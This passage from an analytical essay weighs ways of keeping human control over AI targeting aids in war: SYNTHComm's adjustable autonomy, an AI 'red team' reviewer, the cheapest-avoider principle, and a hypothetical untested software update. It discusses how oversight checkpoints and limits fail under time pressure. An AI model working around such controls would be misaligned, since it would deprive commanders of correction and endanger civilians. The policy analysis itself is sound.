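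On an equaliser, a setting of 0.2 can play a note at a fifth of its volume, but a machine can't carry out a fifth of a strike. An engineer could interpret 0.2 as requiring stronger evidence or as requiring a person's approval, and these would lead to different results. The article doesn't explain how to choose between them or how to measure the frequency of a decision. It also uses S to mean the resulting behaviour in the text but supervisory constraints in a caption. Annett and Giordano are working on a version that uses fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of control between fully human and fully automatic.

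The filter would also do little about an error that stays constant. The record of the Minab school had been out of date for about a decade, and damping the software's quick reactions would not have corrected it.

Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* also proposes more practical measures, including compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, outputs that people can understand, and auditable decision logs. A person at a checkpoint could stop an attack, and the logs could help investigators find a fault afterwards.

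*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, objects to relying on choices made in advance. Agents built on language models pursue goals and add to their memory as they work, so neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can fully explain what they do. This objection is strong against weightings that the agent has to interpret, but weaker against a separate control that keeps a drone inside a set area, because that control works whatever the agent has concluded.

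SYNTHComm improves on blaming the last person to press a button, because Annett and Giordano extend responsibility to the arrangement that produced the decision, which would include the officer who gave Baker 90 seconds. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* takes a more traditional position, in which the commander sets the machine's authority and keeps all responsibility for the mission. This position is simpler, but a commander may not understand the weightings an engineer has written.

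The nearest thing to a test is a simulation by Maathuis and Cools of a different model in which the machine's autonomy also rises and falls with conditions. A person and an AI system have an hour to judge whether a cyberattack on a city's air defences would be proportionate, given that it could also cut hospital data links. The rule for the machine's autonomy is:

change in autonomy = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

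With starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the change is about +0.18, so autonomy begins to rise. Later, trust collapses faster than the oversight process can reduce autonomy, and the machine abruptly loses its authority. The attack scores as proportionate for only 44% of the hour, so the team must delay, replan or abandon it.

Maathuis and Cools consider the model useful because it behaves as military doctrine would predict. But they chose its equations, and no soldiers took part. The model also makes military advantage depend partly on how much authority the machine has, so taking authority away lowers the advantage by assumption. The simulation gives a reason to check how quickly an adjustable system can hand back control, but it can't show whether SYNTHComm would work.

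In October 2026 the US Army's Mad Scientist blog published the pair's *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), which argues for an overhaul of command procedures. Its publication shows some Army interest in their ideas but falls far short of adopting a system.

### Redesigned oversight among allies

Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western armies can't select targets at machine speed and also keep their present form of human oversight. He wants allied governments to agree which judgements must stay human before they fully integrate AI systems, and then to redesign oversight with AI's help.

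Summers starts from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In his example, a lawful strike could kill an important enemy commander but would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks. The commander is about to move to an unknown location. Summers thinks a person has to weigh the strike against the talks and answer for the choice.

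He would have AI help that person by finding precedents or pointing out what might offend an ally. More ambitiously, a second AI system could act as a "red team" and look for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. Summers notes that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That is true only if decisions are made one at a time, so hiring more reviewers remains an alternative to redesigning the process.

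The red team could discover new failures only if it has information the first system lacks. At Minab, a red team that read only the target database would have found a naval facility, while one that searched the web might have found the school.

Summers would leave the decision, and the power to stop a strike, with a person. He also expects commanders to want the extra checks because their careers, and perhaps their freedom, are at risk, although the law often excuses honest mistakes.

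His division leaves out the judgement of what the target is, which mattered at Minab. A policy adviser who believed the building was part of a naval base could have thought carefully about whether to attack and still approved the attack. Allies would need to require a person to judge whether attacking is wise and to confirm what the target is, using evidence independent of the recommendation.

Human review alone may not be enough. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight becomes less effective at correcting errors in a crisis, when people have little time and incomplete information. Summers also acknowledges that software can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning may use up the time the software saved. He says a better design must address these problems, but gives no results from one.

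Allies have not reached the agreement he wants, and some may be moving away from it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets. Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* reports that Britain announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September, partly to help their forces work together. Closer cooperation makes a shared rule more urgent, because without one a British reviewer could receive targets from an ally that had skipped the check Britain requires.

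### The cheapest avoider

Accident law offers another way to divide duties. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accident.

Suppose a supplier could test a classifier in snow with ten days of staff time, whereas separate half-day tests by 200 crews would take 100 days in total. Under the principle, the supplier has the duty to test. An engineer who has already seen the fault also has a duty to warn, since sending a message takes almost no effort.

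Nobody can make this calculation for a failure that nobody has imagined. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a version that helps a little. It identifies the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the result. But in war the knowledge this requires is often divided between the supplier, which knows how its model was trained, and the army, which knows where it intends to fight and may not be willing to tell the supplier.

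The principle also relies on making parties pay for the harm they cause, and in war they often don't have to. Legal protections for armed forces and their contractors can defeat a claim, and the victims may live in an enemy country. A supplier that expects to pay no damages has no financial reason to spend ten days on a test.

Sometimes the people in danger could avoid the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Moving the Minab school away from the naval base might have cost less than rechecking thousands of targets. But under the law of war, an attacker keeps its duties even when the other side has failed to protect its own civilians, and the pupils had no say in where their school was. An enemy who paints vehicles to fool a classifier could also prevent the resulting errors at no cost, but wants them.

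Finally, the principle can overload the operator, because one more look at the screen always seems like little work. Five offices could each give Baker a one-minute check, and she would then have five minutes of work to do in 90 seconds. An army that uses the principle has to add up all the duties it gives to one person.

### An update the night before a mission

Suppose a drone unit receives a new version of its target-recognition aid eight hours before a mission. The aid recommends targets and people approve them. Nobody has tested the new version in the valley where the unit will operate, and nobody knows that it mistakes tractors under tarpaulins for rocket launchers. The unit can't go back to the old version, because the enemy has learned to fool it.

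Neither Wood nor Annett and Giordano discuss such a case, so this table extends their proposals to cover it:

| Duty | Handler model | Synthesized command and control |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The handler runs the new version on local images overnight, with the supplier's help | The team that sets the software's limits must approve each version for local use |
| Warn | The handler tells the crew and commander what failed and what remains untested | The display marks the version as untested, and the log records this |
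| Limit use | The commander sets restrictions on the handler's advice | A rule set beforehand lets an untested version point out objects but not recommend strikes |
| Stop | The handler can halt any strike | The rule blocks recommendations, and a person at a checkpoint can halt a strike |

Under the handler model, the handler finds 300 saved images of the valley whose contents the unit has already confirmed. If covered tractors appear in one image in 100, the set has a 95% chance of including at least one such image. The handler sees the error and warns the crew, and the commander orders a full check of anything under a cover.

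Suppose the aid recommends 40 targets during the mission, ten of them under covers. Under the handler model, reviewers check only those ten, which takes five reviewers 1 hour 40 minutes at 50 minutes per target. Under synthesized command and control, the aid only points out the same 40 objects, and the reviewers have to check them all. That takes 6 hours 40 minutes, by which time real launchers may have moved. The handler model therefore gives the same protection against the tractor error with a quarter of the work.

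The result changes if the fault appears in only one image in 3,000, because there is then about a 90% chance that the handler's 300 images won't contain it. The crew would probably start the mission with more confidence than the test justified. The blanket rule doesn't depend on finding the fault, so reviewers would still check every object. If they catch eight errors in ten, as in the earlier example of target review, they would stop most wrong strikes.

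That protection lasts only as long as commanders keep the rule, and a commander who sees launchers escaping during a seven-hour review may switch the rule off. The handler, meanwhile, has spent the night before a mission testing software instead of sleeping. If a wrong strike follows, the farmers suffer the most under either proposal. The handler model also places responsibility on the tired handler, while synthesized command and control extends it to the people who set and approved the limits.

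The unit could combine the two by making the blanket rule the default and using the handler's test to decide where to relax it. After 300 clean images, the commander might let the aid recommend isolated targets but keep the full review near farms and homes. The failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the test wouldn't justify removing the rule altogether.

The supplier or the army could also have avoided the late rush by banning updates in the last three days before a mission. An integrator would be well placed to enforce that ban because it would know both the supplier's schedule and the unit's. The commander would need the power to make an exception in this case, because the enemy could already fool the old version.
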